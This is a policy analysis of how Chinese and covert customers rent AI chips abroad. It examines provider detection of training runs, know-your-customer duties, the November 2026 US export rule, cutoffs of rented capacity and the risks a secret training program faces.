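Clusters that train one model together have to exchange data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that a provider could look for this by checking how much data a cluster sends and which internet addresses it communicates with. But the provider can't see what the machines at the other end are doing, so detection would be difficult unless the companies hosting the clusters shared information.

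Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is likely feasible*. They propose a detection method based on realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can measure, and report that it works efficiently across the ways of splitting a run that they analysed. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method depends on each provider being able to classify the work on its own chips.

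Heim and colleagues thought that splitting a training run among providers would be impractical for another reason. If regulators set a reporting threshold just above existing models, and the next generation needed ten times as much computing, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that Heim and colleagues used as their example, so a developer could train a comparable model with one provider without reaching it.

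Providers could solve much of the problem by pooling their records, but they are competitors, and sharing details of customers' training runs would raise confidentiality and antitrust concerns. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* concluded that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was not advancing quickly enough to deal with the risk.

### Rental as a source of intelligence

Tan presents the US government's power to demand cloud providers' records as a reason to let Chinese companies keep renting from American clouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American providers about foreigners outside the United States. A Chinese developer that rents from an American company leaves records of how much it trains and when, and the government could not get such records from a chip inside China. According to Heim and colleagues,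 the government used the law in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. Knowing how much training took place and when would help analysts judge how quickly Chinese developers are progressing. They would learn much more from code and data, but a customer that uses confidential computing could prevent the provider from reading either, and so from handing them over.

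Developers that worry about American intelligence can also rent compute in third countries. Tan suspects this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent there, but price or chip availability could also explain the preference.

Even if Tan is right about the motive, the records of companies that do rent from American clouds could still be valuable. A developer of commercial chatbots may accept some exposure in return for good chips, and its training records would help show what Chinese companies can do. American intelligence is most concerned about military programs, but they have much more reason to avoid American clouds, so it would probably learn the least about them.

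Chinese companies' response to the November 2026 rule may show how much this exposure matters to them. Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage them to consider renting in the United States, where the new rule does not apply. If many of them move, they will still have access to the chips, but the U.S. government will be able to get records of their work more easily. If few move despite needing the capacity, that would support Tan's explanation, although they might also fear that Congress will restrict renting in the United States next.

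## What providers must find out about their customers

A provider can recognise a training run from its power draw without knowing whose it is. Customer identification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, is meant to establish who signed the rental contract, who owns the company that signed, and whose work runs on the chips. A company register and a passport will usually settle who signed. Ownership can take weeks to trace if it runs through several countries. A secret program most needs to hide who is using the chips, and no register records that.

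A duty to identify customers requires a provider to collect information about them, check it and keep it on file. The provider has to tell a government what it found only if it also has a duty to report, and has to turn a customer away only if it has a duty to refuse. A secret program might be able to rent compute for years from a provider that only identifies its customers, as long as nobody asks to see the file.

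### What banks do

The idea of requiring providers to check their customers comes from banking. American banks must verify who their customers are and who ultimately owns or controls them, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and that compliance was low. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums across days and accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

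Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) describes proposals to extend customer identification requirements to companies that issue payment stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) and to start a whistleblower program for violations of banking and sanctions law.

Know-your-customer rules for banks don't transfer neatly to cloud compute. The Financial Action Task Force sets common international standards for banking and publishes the names of countries that fall short, so a bank in Kuala Lumpur has much the same obligations as one in New York. Nothing similar exists for cloud providers. Providers also have less to check than banks, which can compare a customer's payments with its line of business. Training models is an ordinary use of a large cluster, and the files may be encrypted.

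Providers have an easier task than banks in one respect, because few customers rent thousands of accelerators. A provider could afford to send someone to visit each of these customers. Banks have to sift through millions of accounts, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer rules for compute providers. The rules would apply only to customers whose total computation reached the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and the government would review the threshold regularly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

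A customer with 758 H100s is over the BIS threshold on the first day, but at 40% utilisation it would need about two years to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to keep a running total of each customer's compute use and do the checks before the customer reached that figure. The contract would often make the eventual total clear in advance.

The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. It would identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it, and check the answers against government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. It would keep checking during the contract, in case the customer bought more capacity than its project should need or used it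 in an unexpected way.

Providers would keep records of the customers they accepted and of those they refused. They would report a customer to the government if it matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggested signs such as:

- a place on the Entity List or the US sanctions list
- owners, directors, internet addresses or large data transfers that point to a country of concern
- money whose source is unclear
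- a request for far more computing than the leading models need

The duty to refuse that they proposed for providers was much narrower than the duty to report. They suggested requiring providers to have a licence to sell above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List, but did not want to extend this to every Chinese company. They thought the government should first use the checks to learn what Chinese customers were doing. The November 2026 rule goes further, covering any company headquartered in China.

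Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose. The provider can find clues to the type of work in the order and the machines' measurements, but can't tell from either who will receive the finished model.

### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule on 29 January 2024. It would have covered American providers of raw computing capacity and their foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that each would have needed a written customer identification program suited to its risks. Commerce also asked for comments on audits and on whether the government should approve each program in advance. Fenwick's *Commerce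 Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal carried significant civil and criminal penalties.

The proposal would have required providers to identify foreign customers and to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreigner training a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that the proposal defined "knowledge" broadly, much as the export rules do. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the Commerce Secretary could also have imposed prohibitions or conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

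None of these requirements is in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a policy database entry, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump's administration has revoked the one on AI, Executive Order 14110, according to a notice from the White House (2025). The notice still lists the other, Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued on the last full day of his first term. That order directs Commerce to propose customer checks for cloud providers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains. Commerce could probably use it to revive the identification requirement, but might need another legal basis for the reports on AI training.

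American cloud providers therefore seem to have no general duty to identify their foreign customers, as was also the case when Egan and Heim wrote. But Arnold & Porter note that the government already expects companies to know their customers, including who the end user is, to comply with export controls and sanctions. A provider that serves a sanctioned company can be penalized even though no rule specifies exactly which documents it must collect.

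### Checks that come with the chips

The existing duties come mostly from chip controls. In May 2025, alongside its warning about training models for weapons or military intelligence, BIS published a list of warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips. They included a buyer that had never received such chips before the October 2022 controls, and a data center that could not show it had the power and cooling to run the chips it had ordered. BIS also advised sellers to check where a new customer's parent company is headquartered. The warning signs are guidance, and a seller may proceed once it has resolved them. If it ignores them, BIS can more easily argue that the seller knew about any violation.

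#### H200 licences

In January 2026 customer checks became a condition of some export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China and Macau for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not.

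The exporter must certify that the company receiving the chips will screen its remote users, and must describe these checks and the building's physical security. It must also list any remote end users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. This is the most direct American requirement concerning end users, because the government gets their names before the chips leave the country.

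A cloud company in Shanghai that received H200s under such a licence would have to refuse iFlytek, which is on the Entity List, unless iFlytek had its own authorisation. A Chinese company would then be screening other Chinese companies for the US government, which is the weak point of the requirement. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but American officials can't easily inspect a server room in Shanghai.

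Oddly, if the same Shanghai company wants H200s for its own data center in Johor, Malaysia, BIS reviews the licence application under the policy with a presumption of denial.

#### Ownership under the November rule

The most important change for overseas providers was the November 2026 rule, which requires data centers as well as chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". The Bureau of Industry and Security specifies that this includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country.

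These checks are broader than the licence requirement. Whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but due diligence covers any Chinese ownership, including a minority stake that would not make a licence necessary. BIS presumably wants providers to notice such stakes because a minority investor can still control a company, and the customer may be buying on that investor's behalf.

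The rule also gives providers some reason to ask what customers will use the compute for, since a provider that relies on the exemption for recommender systems needs to know that its customer is training one.

The licensing requirement includes no general duty to report customers. Above the threshold, a provider must either refuse the customer or apply for a licence, which means telling BIS whom it wants to serve. Below the threshold, it can accept an order from a customer it has identified as Chinese without telling anyone.

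Another BIS rule, from September 2025, treats companies as listed if parties on the Entity List own at least half of them. The law firm Reed Smith says this creates an affirmative duty to determine ownership. A supplier that can't work out what percentage of a customer a listed company owns needs a licence. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. If the suspension ended on schedule, and if the newly listed Megaspeed owns at least half of its subsidiary Speedmatrix, the rule now treats Speedmatrix as listed too.

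#### Nvidia's revenue condition

In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers of its own requirement that at least 51% of their revenue come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

This limits how much a provider can depend on Chinese customers, but it does not necessarily require the provider to refuse any particular one. A provider with $1 billion in annual revenue could still earn $490 million from China. At the November price of $5.45 per chip-hour, $490 million would pay for about 10,000 B200s running all year, enough for roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days.

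To calculate the percentage, a provider has to identify its customers at least as Chinese or non-Chinese. A provider close to the limit has a strong incentive to accept a customer's claim to be Singaporean. It is unclear how Nvidia checks the figures, or whether it classifies customers by the address on the contract or by their ultimate parent company.

### Duties outside the United States

Most of the known rentals took place in Southeast Asia, so the law there matters. Singapore, Malaysia, Japan and the European Union all require banks to identify their customers, but none appears to have a comparable requirement for companies that rent out AI chips.

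Malaysia, Singapore and the EU have laws that address parts of the problem. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, which makes smuggling harder but doesn't affect customers who use chips that stay in Malaysia. In Singapore, lying to a supplier about who will receive its servers can be fraud, and prosecutors charged three men on that basis in February 2025. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of large models, but a developer working in secret is unlikely to comply.

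A Malaysian provider has to identify its customers mainly because US law applies to the American chips in its data center. Host governments could add their own requirements if they fear US penalties more than losing revenue.

### One rental across three countries

In a hypothetical case, a company in Singapore signs a one-year contract with a Malaysian-owned provider for 3,000 H100s in Johor, which total 47 million TPP, about four times the BIS threshold. A holding company in Dubai owns the Singapore company outright and has no Chinese shareholders. The Singapore company resells all the capacity to a laboratory in Shenzhen, which trains a language model on it.

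| Duty | Does it apply? | What it would find | What the provider must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | No, never adopted | The Singapore signatory and the Dubai owner; the laboratory too, if the provider asks about subletting or notices traffic to Shenzhen | Report if the customer looks high-risk |
| January 2024 proposal | No; it would not have covered an independent Malaysian provider anyway | The Singapore signatory | Report if it knows that the work could produce a model useful for cyberattacks |
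| H200 licence conditions | No, the chips are not in China | The laboratory, by name | Keep out unauthorised users |
| November 2026 rule | Yes | The signatory and the owner; the laboratory only if the provider looks beyond ownership | Get a licence or refuse, once it knows about the laboratory |
| Nvidia's revenue condition | Reportedly | Possibly nothing, because the money comes from Singapore | Keep Chinese revenue below half |

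If the laboratory owned the Singapore company, a competent ownership check would find this. Here, the check correctly traces ownership to Dubai but does not reveal the laboratory. The November rule still covers the arrangement because it includes indirect access, but the provider has to learn about the laboratory from a source other than ownership records.

Providers' duties to identify their customers are much stronger than they were before November 2026, but uneven. Overseas providers with large customers must now find out who owns those customers. Their duty to find out who uses the chips comes mostly from the risk of having "knowledge" without a licence. The requirements are weakest for the customer's purpose, which a provider has to establish only in particular cases.

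### Shell companies and payment trails

Even finding out who owns a customer can be hard. Egan and Heim note that FinCEN has also struggled with shell companies (companies with no real business of their own), despite its legal powers and decades of practice. Alibaba's link to its Singapore shell became public only through documents seen by reporters.

Governments have tried to solve this with registers of beneficial owners. From January 2024, the United States required companies registered there to tell FinCEN who controlled them. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* lists a further revision that took effect on 14 August 2026. In any case, an American register is of little use for checking a Singapore company that has an owner in Dubai and no American business.

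The usefulness of registers also depends on the ownership threshold the law sets. If a Shanghai company owns 40% of a Singapore start-up and the Singaporean founders own the rest, the Shanghai stake exceeds the 25% that Egan and Heim would have providers look for, but falls short of the half that BIS uses for companies on the Entity List. The start-up is headquartered in Singapore and probably has no parent, so it needs no licence under § 744.24 on its own account. A provider doing due diligence under the November rule would find the Shanghai stake and then have to decide whether it mattered.

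A better reply to the objection is that someone has to pay, and sums this large pass through banks, which have their own duty to know where money comes from. The contract in the example would cost about $42 million at November prices, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on B200s about four times as much. As Egan and Heim point out, customers already have ownership papers ready for their banks, so a provider that requests them isn't asking for anything unusual. Egan and Heim also suggest that a customer unable to explain its funding could lose access.

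Payment records are probably more useful to an investigator than to the provider. The provider sees only the account that pays its invoices, which in this case belongs to a Singapore company. The company's bank sees the money arriving from Shenzhen, but a Chinese laboratory buying computing services from a Singapore company looks like normal trade, and the bank doesn't know which chips are involved. An investigator with the power to demand both sets of records could connect them quickly.

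### Resellers and reluctant providers

A reseller is often the only company that knows the end user. The 2024 proposal would have extended customer identification requirements to foreign resellers of American cloud services, and Egan and Heim proposed that providers look into subletting. Even without such a rule, a provider can contractually require resellers to name their large customers, and refuse to deal with those that won't. This works only if the reseller tells the truth, which a reseller set up to hide a customer won't do.

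Providers may also prefer not to know who the end user is, for the same commercial reasons that discourage them from examining customers' work. The experience of American banks before 1985 suggests that many companies will neglect to check their customers if nobody enforces the requirement.

Liability gives providers a reason to check their customers, since deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge under the November rule. The Bank of Boston case suggests that one well-publicised penalty can change an industry's habits. But the incentive is to keep good records of those checks. A provider that asked for ownership papers, received convincing ones and saw nothing suspicious has a strong defence even if the papers were misleading, so it has little reason to investigate further.

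Employees have less to lose from disclosing a rental than the company does. Insiders revealed most of the known rentals to reporters, and none of them seems to have needed a reward. The whistleblower program that Debevoise describes covers banking and sanctions violations. A similar program for chip rentals might reveal more about end users than another form for customers to fill in.

### Can BIS check the checkers?

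BIS is a small agency with few officers abroad, and it also polices exports of other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. It expected the H200 policy alone to bring in 100 more licence applications a year. FinCEN, which mainly receives and analyses reports from banks, had funding for 350 staff in the 2024 budget. BIS gets no comparable reports from cloud providers and depends on licence applications, tips and its own investigations.

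The number of rentals it would need to examine may be manageable, though. IAPS cites reports that China could be using the equivalent of 670,000 H100s remotely, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. That would be fewer than 900 rentals if every customer rented the most the BIS threshold allows, or about 20 if each rental were the size of Tencent's contract in Japan. The actual number is presumably in between, and even a small agency could read a few hundred files.

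Those figures cover only customers already identified as Chinese. They would not include the laboratory in Shenzhen, because its contract is in the name of a Singapore company with an owner in Dubai. To find it, BIS or the provider would have to examine large customers from Singapore, Dubai and Tokyo just as closely, though nearly all of them are legitimate.

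## How rented capacity can be cut off

The United States can't recall a chip it has exported, but a rented chip stays in a data center where the operator can turn it off. Egan and Heim argued for supervising rentals partly for this reason, writing that a remote customer gets only "point-in-time" computing power.

Deciding to cut off a customer can take years, although the shutoff itself takes minutes. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put it on the Entity List in November 2026. A program that needs its chips for six months could be done with them before a decision is made.

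### Who can end a rental

The provider can cut off a customer fastest, by disabling its accounts or, on bare-metal servers, blocking its network connections. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider do this without a court order if it believes continuing service would break the law. If one customer leases the whole facility and runs the network itself, the provider has cruder options, such as switching off the power.

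The owner of the building can end a rental even if the provider wants to continue. DayOne, a Southeast Asian data center company, is terminating its contracts with Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia. An eight-chip B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts could power roughly 10,000 B200s. DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November, the day after the US listing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DayOne will formally end the relationship within 90 days.

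Speedmatrix could in principle move its servers to another building, but Malaysia's government has made this difficult. On 24 November the trade ministry said it would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that Washington had just listed (Hürriyet Daily News, *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, is presumably one of the seven, since Washington listed it at the same time. The notice is advice, not an order, but Malaysia acted within a day, much sooner than one would expect from a government reluctant to lose revenue.

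Nvidia has less power over chips that are already running. It says its chips contain no kill switch, so its influence comes from supplying new chips, software updates and spare parts. If Nvidia withdrew support, a customer might not notice for months, until enough chips had broken without being replaced to slow its work. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also restrict repairs by withdrawing its May 2026 permission to keep servicing certain chips.

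A provider that wants to grow is more exposed to pressure from chip sellers. In November 2026, companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would refuse to supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). That condition is stricter than Nvidia's own limit of about half, and much stricter than the law, which sets a threshold and allows licences.

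The US government can act through export licences, the Entity List or Treasury sanctions. Sanctions are the most severe, because they generally bar Americans from any dealings with the target, often from the day they are announced. An Entity List designation mainly restricts shipments of American goods, so it may not forbid a Malaysian landlord from supplying a listed company with space and electricity. DayOne, which depends on lenders and on customers that need American chips, is leaving anyway, probably because it doesn't want to test the limits of the law.

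### Russia, Nayara and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft, Amazon and Google stopped taking new cloud customers in Russia in March 2022, within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, but many existing customers kept their service. In March 2024, Microsoft moved to suspend Russian companies' access to dozens of its business cloud products after new EU sanctions restricted the supply of such software. These companies had already had two years to move their data and find a Russian provider.

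The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off its email and other services four days later. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law, although neither US nor Indian law required it to. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. A covert program could hardly sue, since it would have to explain in court what it was doing.

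The third case began when the Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, saying that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere.

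These cases show that large providers will cut off companies and even parts of allied governments. They are weaker evidence about training runs, because none of the three customers is known to have lost a cluster of thousands of accelerators. Access to such a cluster may also be harder to restore. Microsoft could restore Nayara's email by re-enabling its accounts, but a provider that has cut off a training customer may have rented the chips to someone else within a week.

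The Israeli case is the closest to a covert program, because the provider apparently didn't know what its customer was doing until reporters told it. Seven weeks passed between their article and the cutoff, which is more than half the length of a 90-day training run.

### The first weeks of the 90-day period

A week before the November 2026 rule took effect, Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The companies expected the scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's Alice Huang to lead to tighter controls.

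Providers that were already over the threshold have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. By early December there were no reports of a provider switching off a Chinese company's running cluster because of the rule. Most of the known effects are on capacity that companies had planned to add.

Tencent may already have lost some of the compute it rents abroad. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that everyone in China had less advanced compute to work with, no matter when they had started leasing abroad. He expected delays in training Tencent's next models. He didn't say how many chips Tencent had lost or when, so he may have meant capacity that it expected to lose in February. Alibaba said only that the rule could affect some of its data center plans and that it was still assessing the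 effects.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent is considering moving as much as half. But none of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to Faisal's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips* (2026).

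Banks have reacted faster than the renters. By 18 November, a day before the rule took effect, Citi and JPMorgan had written US chip-export terms into a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a former Megaspeed supplier, as Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reports. Lenders now commonly want to see a US export licence before they release money for chips, and they inspect lists of end customers. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes three of the deals:

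- Bridge's $6.6 billion loan, partly for Malaysian sites that serve ByteDance and other customers, is delayed.
- At least one bank declined to underwrite a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, which has a Malaysian facility serving Alibaba.
- A private credit fund stepped back from lending GMI Cloud $300 million for Nvidia chips in Thailand, which Tencent was expected to use.

*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) puts the affected loans at $7.8 billion across four deals and notes no reports of a cancelled deal. Lenders can't cut off a customer's access themselves, but a provider that can't borrow can't buy the chips it has promised. Lenders are also asking who the end customers are, a question that a provider holding convincing ownership papers might have preferred not to ask.

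Some sellers have given up on Chinese demand. Since the rule took effect, thousands of B300s have come up for resale, many of them meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Stan reports that B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. Asian data centers are looking for American customers instead. So the rule has made chips somewhat easier to rent for anyone a provider does not regard as Chinese.

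Providers that already depend on Chinese customers would lose more by cutting them off. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate the Southeast Asian rental market. DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. In October DayOne secured about $3.67 billion in additional financing to expand in Johor. It could afford to drop Speedmatrix, but dropping its largest customer might leave it unable to repay its lenders. A provider in that position will probably apply for a licence and may be tempted to continue without one if BIS refuses.

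The 90-day notice period saves providers from having to break contracts overnight, but it also gives their customers time to finish large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 15,000 B200s, as many as Tencent rented from a Japanese provider, can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A company with a cluster of that size could have started a large new run on 19 November and finished before the deadline.

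### What the customer loses

The first effect of a cutoff is delay. The customer has to find a new cluster, move its data there and adapt its software to different machines. This could take months if it has to replace several thousand connected chips.

A customer that is cut off may also lose money. Apex's recorded deposits with Megaspeed came to $3.64 billion. The deposits are refundable, but getting them back depends on Megaspeed's ability to pay, and Megaspeed is now on a blacklist and losing landlords. Apex has a claim on Speedmatrix's business as security, but as a Chinese-owned company it probably couldn't take the servers without a US licence. It would need someone else to buy them, at a time when many similar machines are for sale.

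After a cutoff, the customer's files may remain on the provider's disks. The customer will usually have another copy of the training data, so the main danger is that someone else examines the files. Encryption reduces that danger if the customer holds the keys.

How much a customer keeps after being cut off depends mostly on whether it has copied its checkpoints elsewhere. With a recent copy, it can resume training on another provider's machines or its own, and loses only the work done since that checkpoint. Copying out a full checkpoint of a frontier model might take half a day, so a customer that starts one copy a day would have a complete copy no more than about a day and a half old. A customer that keeps its checkpoints only on the provider's disks can lose everything at once, unless it gets advance notice or the provider lets it back in.

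A customer that can't find new chips of the same kind can still use its half-trained model, though the model won't work as well as the finished one would have. The customer can often improve it with a short final stage of training on far fewer chips. The customer could also try to continue training on Huawei's chips, but would have to adapt its training software first.

### A simple model of interruption

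Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program has a 5% chance each month of losing access to its rented chips. The chance of getting through *n* months without a cutoff is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 74% for six months and 54% for twelve.

If the program has no usable checkpoints, it must restart the run after every cutoff. The average running time before it completes a run of *T* months is then (e^(λT) − 1)/λ, where λ = −ln 0.95, or about 0.051 cutoffs per month. If it has checkpoints, it needs only *T* months of running time in total, plus the time it spends looking for new chips. The table assumes that each search takes two months and that the program loses almost no work between the last checkpoint and the cutoff.

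| Length of run | Chance of no cutoff | Average time without checkpoints | Average time with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 3.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 74% | 7.7 months | 6.6 months |
| 12 months | 54% | 18.3 months | 13.2 months |

Checkpoints make little difference to the average delay for a short run, because most short runs finish without being cut off. For a year-long run, they reduce the program's average delay from more than six months to about five weeks.

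The assumed search time matters most. If finding new chips takes six months instead of two, a twelve-month run with checkpoints takes 15.7 months on average. If no provider will take the customer, the run never finishes, even with checkpoints.

The model is least realistic about that possibility because it treats cutoffs as independent events. The November rule affected every Chinese renter at once. If a program split its work evenly among five providers, each with an independent 5% monthly risk of cutoff, it would have a 23% chance of losing at least one provider in any month, but each loss would take only a fifth of its chips. If a single government decision could end all five contracts, the chance of losing everything would be much the same as with one provider.

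### Long contracts and finished models

The Chinese customers who signed the five-to-seven-year contracts Tan describes can't have expected a 5% monthly risk of being cut off, because a five-year contract would then have less than a 5% chance of running its full term. For that chance to reach 50%, the monthly risk can be no more than about 1.2%, and at that rate a six-month run would finish uninterrupted 93% of the time.

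The long contracts are evidence of what the customers expected, which turned out to be wrong. A contract generally can't oblige a provider to break the law, so a seven-year term gives the customer little protection against a new rule, though it does protect them if the provider finds someone willing to pay more. The lower figure may be more accurate for a covert program, as long as neither the provider nor the government suspects anything.

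Some providers may also be able to ignore the US government. One that owns all the chips it needs, borrows from local banks and has a sympathetic government could keep serving a Chinese customer after February. It would risk losing its future supply of American chips and possibly being added to the Entity List. Few large commercial providers seem likely to accept those risks for one customer. A state-owned provider might, or one whose owners care more about the customer's project than about the rental business.

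A cutoff also comes too late to stop a model whose weights have already left the data center. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max the week the rule took effect. If it trained the model partly in Southeast Asia, as it reportedly did with earlier Qwen models, the rule can delay the next version but can't recall this one. Egan and Heim's contrast between exported and rented chips holds for the chips themselves, but trained weights are as hard to recall as an exported chip and much easier to copy.

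### Can the United States do this only once?

Before the November rule, some people saw the possibility of a cutoff as a reason to let Chinese companies keep renting. As Tan sets out the argument, the United States could restrict cloud access quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it "can pull this lever only once". Chinese companies that lost their rented chips would switch to domestic ones, so a second threat would have little effect. Acting early would give up that leverage for a small immediate gain. Egan and Heim worried in 2023 that a complete ban would lead China to concentrate on its own chips or find access elsewhere.

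The argument depends on Chinese companies staying dependent on rented compute while the United States waits to cut it off. There were signs that they would. ABC News reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If so, a cutoff a year later would have hurt more.

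Tan also gives reasons to think the leverage was shrinking. Beijing has pushed technology companies toward Chinese chips whatever Washington does, and it was unenthusiastic about the offer of H200s. On this view, waiting would have let Chinese companies train several more generations of models on American chips, and the United States would have lost its leverage anyway. Nobody can retract those models, which seems to me the strongest reason not to wait.

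Cutting off rentals may also make export licences a stronger bargaining tool. A Chinese company that can rent B200s in Malaysia has little reason to make concessions for permission to buy a weaker chip. If it couldn't rent them, a licence for chips slightly better than China's own would be more valuable to it. Tan notes that the United States might not need to impose controls, because the legal authority to do so would work as a threat.

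The United States could threaten a cutoff more than once. In 2025 it extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on its restricted lists, and China responded with broad limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. BIS could likewise suspend the November rule or approve licences under it, then threaten to cut off access again. But after one cutoff, Chinese companies would probably never again rely on rented American chips as heavily as they did in 2026.

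Events in the first weeks partly support both views. The three big Chinese companies have begun to shift their spending, as the argument for waiting predicts, and China has threatened countermeasures. But the companies are waiting to see how strictly the United States will enforce the rule before they decide how much to move. They would have little reason to wait if Chinese chips were already good enough, so the United States still seems to have some leverage. It will keep more of that leverage if BIS licenses many existing rentals before 17 February, which would also let customers keep using the chips they rent.

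## Whether a secret program could run on rented chips

The argument against renting rests on what a provider can see, has to ask and can switch off. But a covert program hides from a government or an inspectorate, and the provider is usually neither. If the provider recognises a training run, the program is in danger only if someone who wants to stop it finds out before the run ends. None of the argument's four premises addresses whether that would happen.

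Suppose a state that US rules bar from buying B200s has a program that needs 14,300 of them for 90 days, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether renting suits the program depends heavily on who the provider is and who else is watching.

### A large American provider

A large American cloud company is about the worst choice for a program hiding from the US government. The company runs the servers, keeps the billing and usage records, and employs lawyers who would review an order of this size. The company has no general duty to identify foreign customers, but if the chips are abroad, the order is 43 times the threshold in the November rule, and serving a sanctioned customer is an offence wherever the chips are. The company will therefore probably find out who the customer is, as much out of caution as legal duty, and the government can then demand its records.

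American companies also tend to comply quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), when the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by letter, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. This case involved Anthropic's own models rather than chips rented to a customer, but a company that cuts off all its users to comply with a government letter is unlikely to take risks for a single customer.

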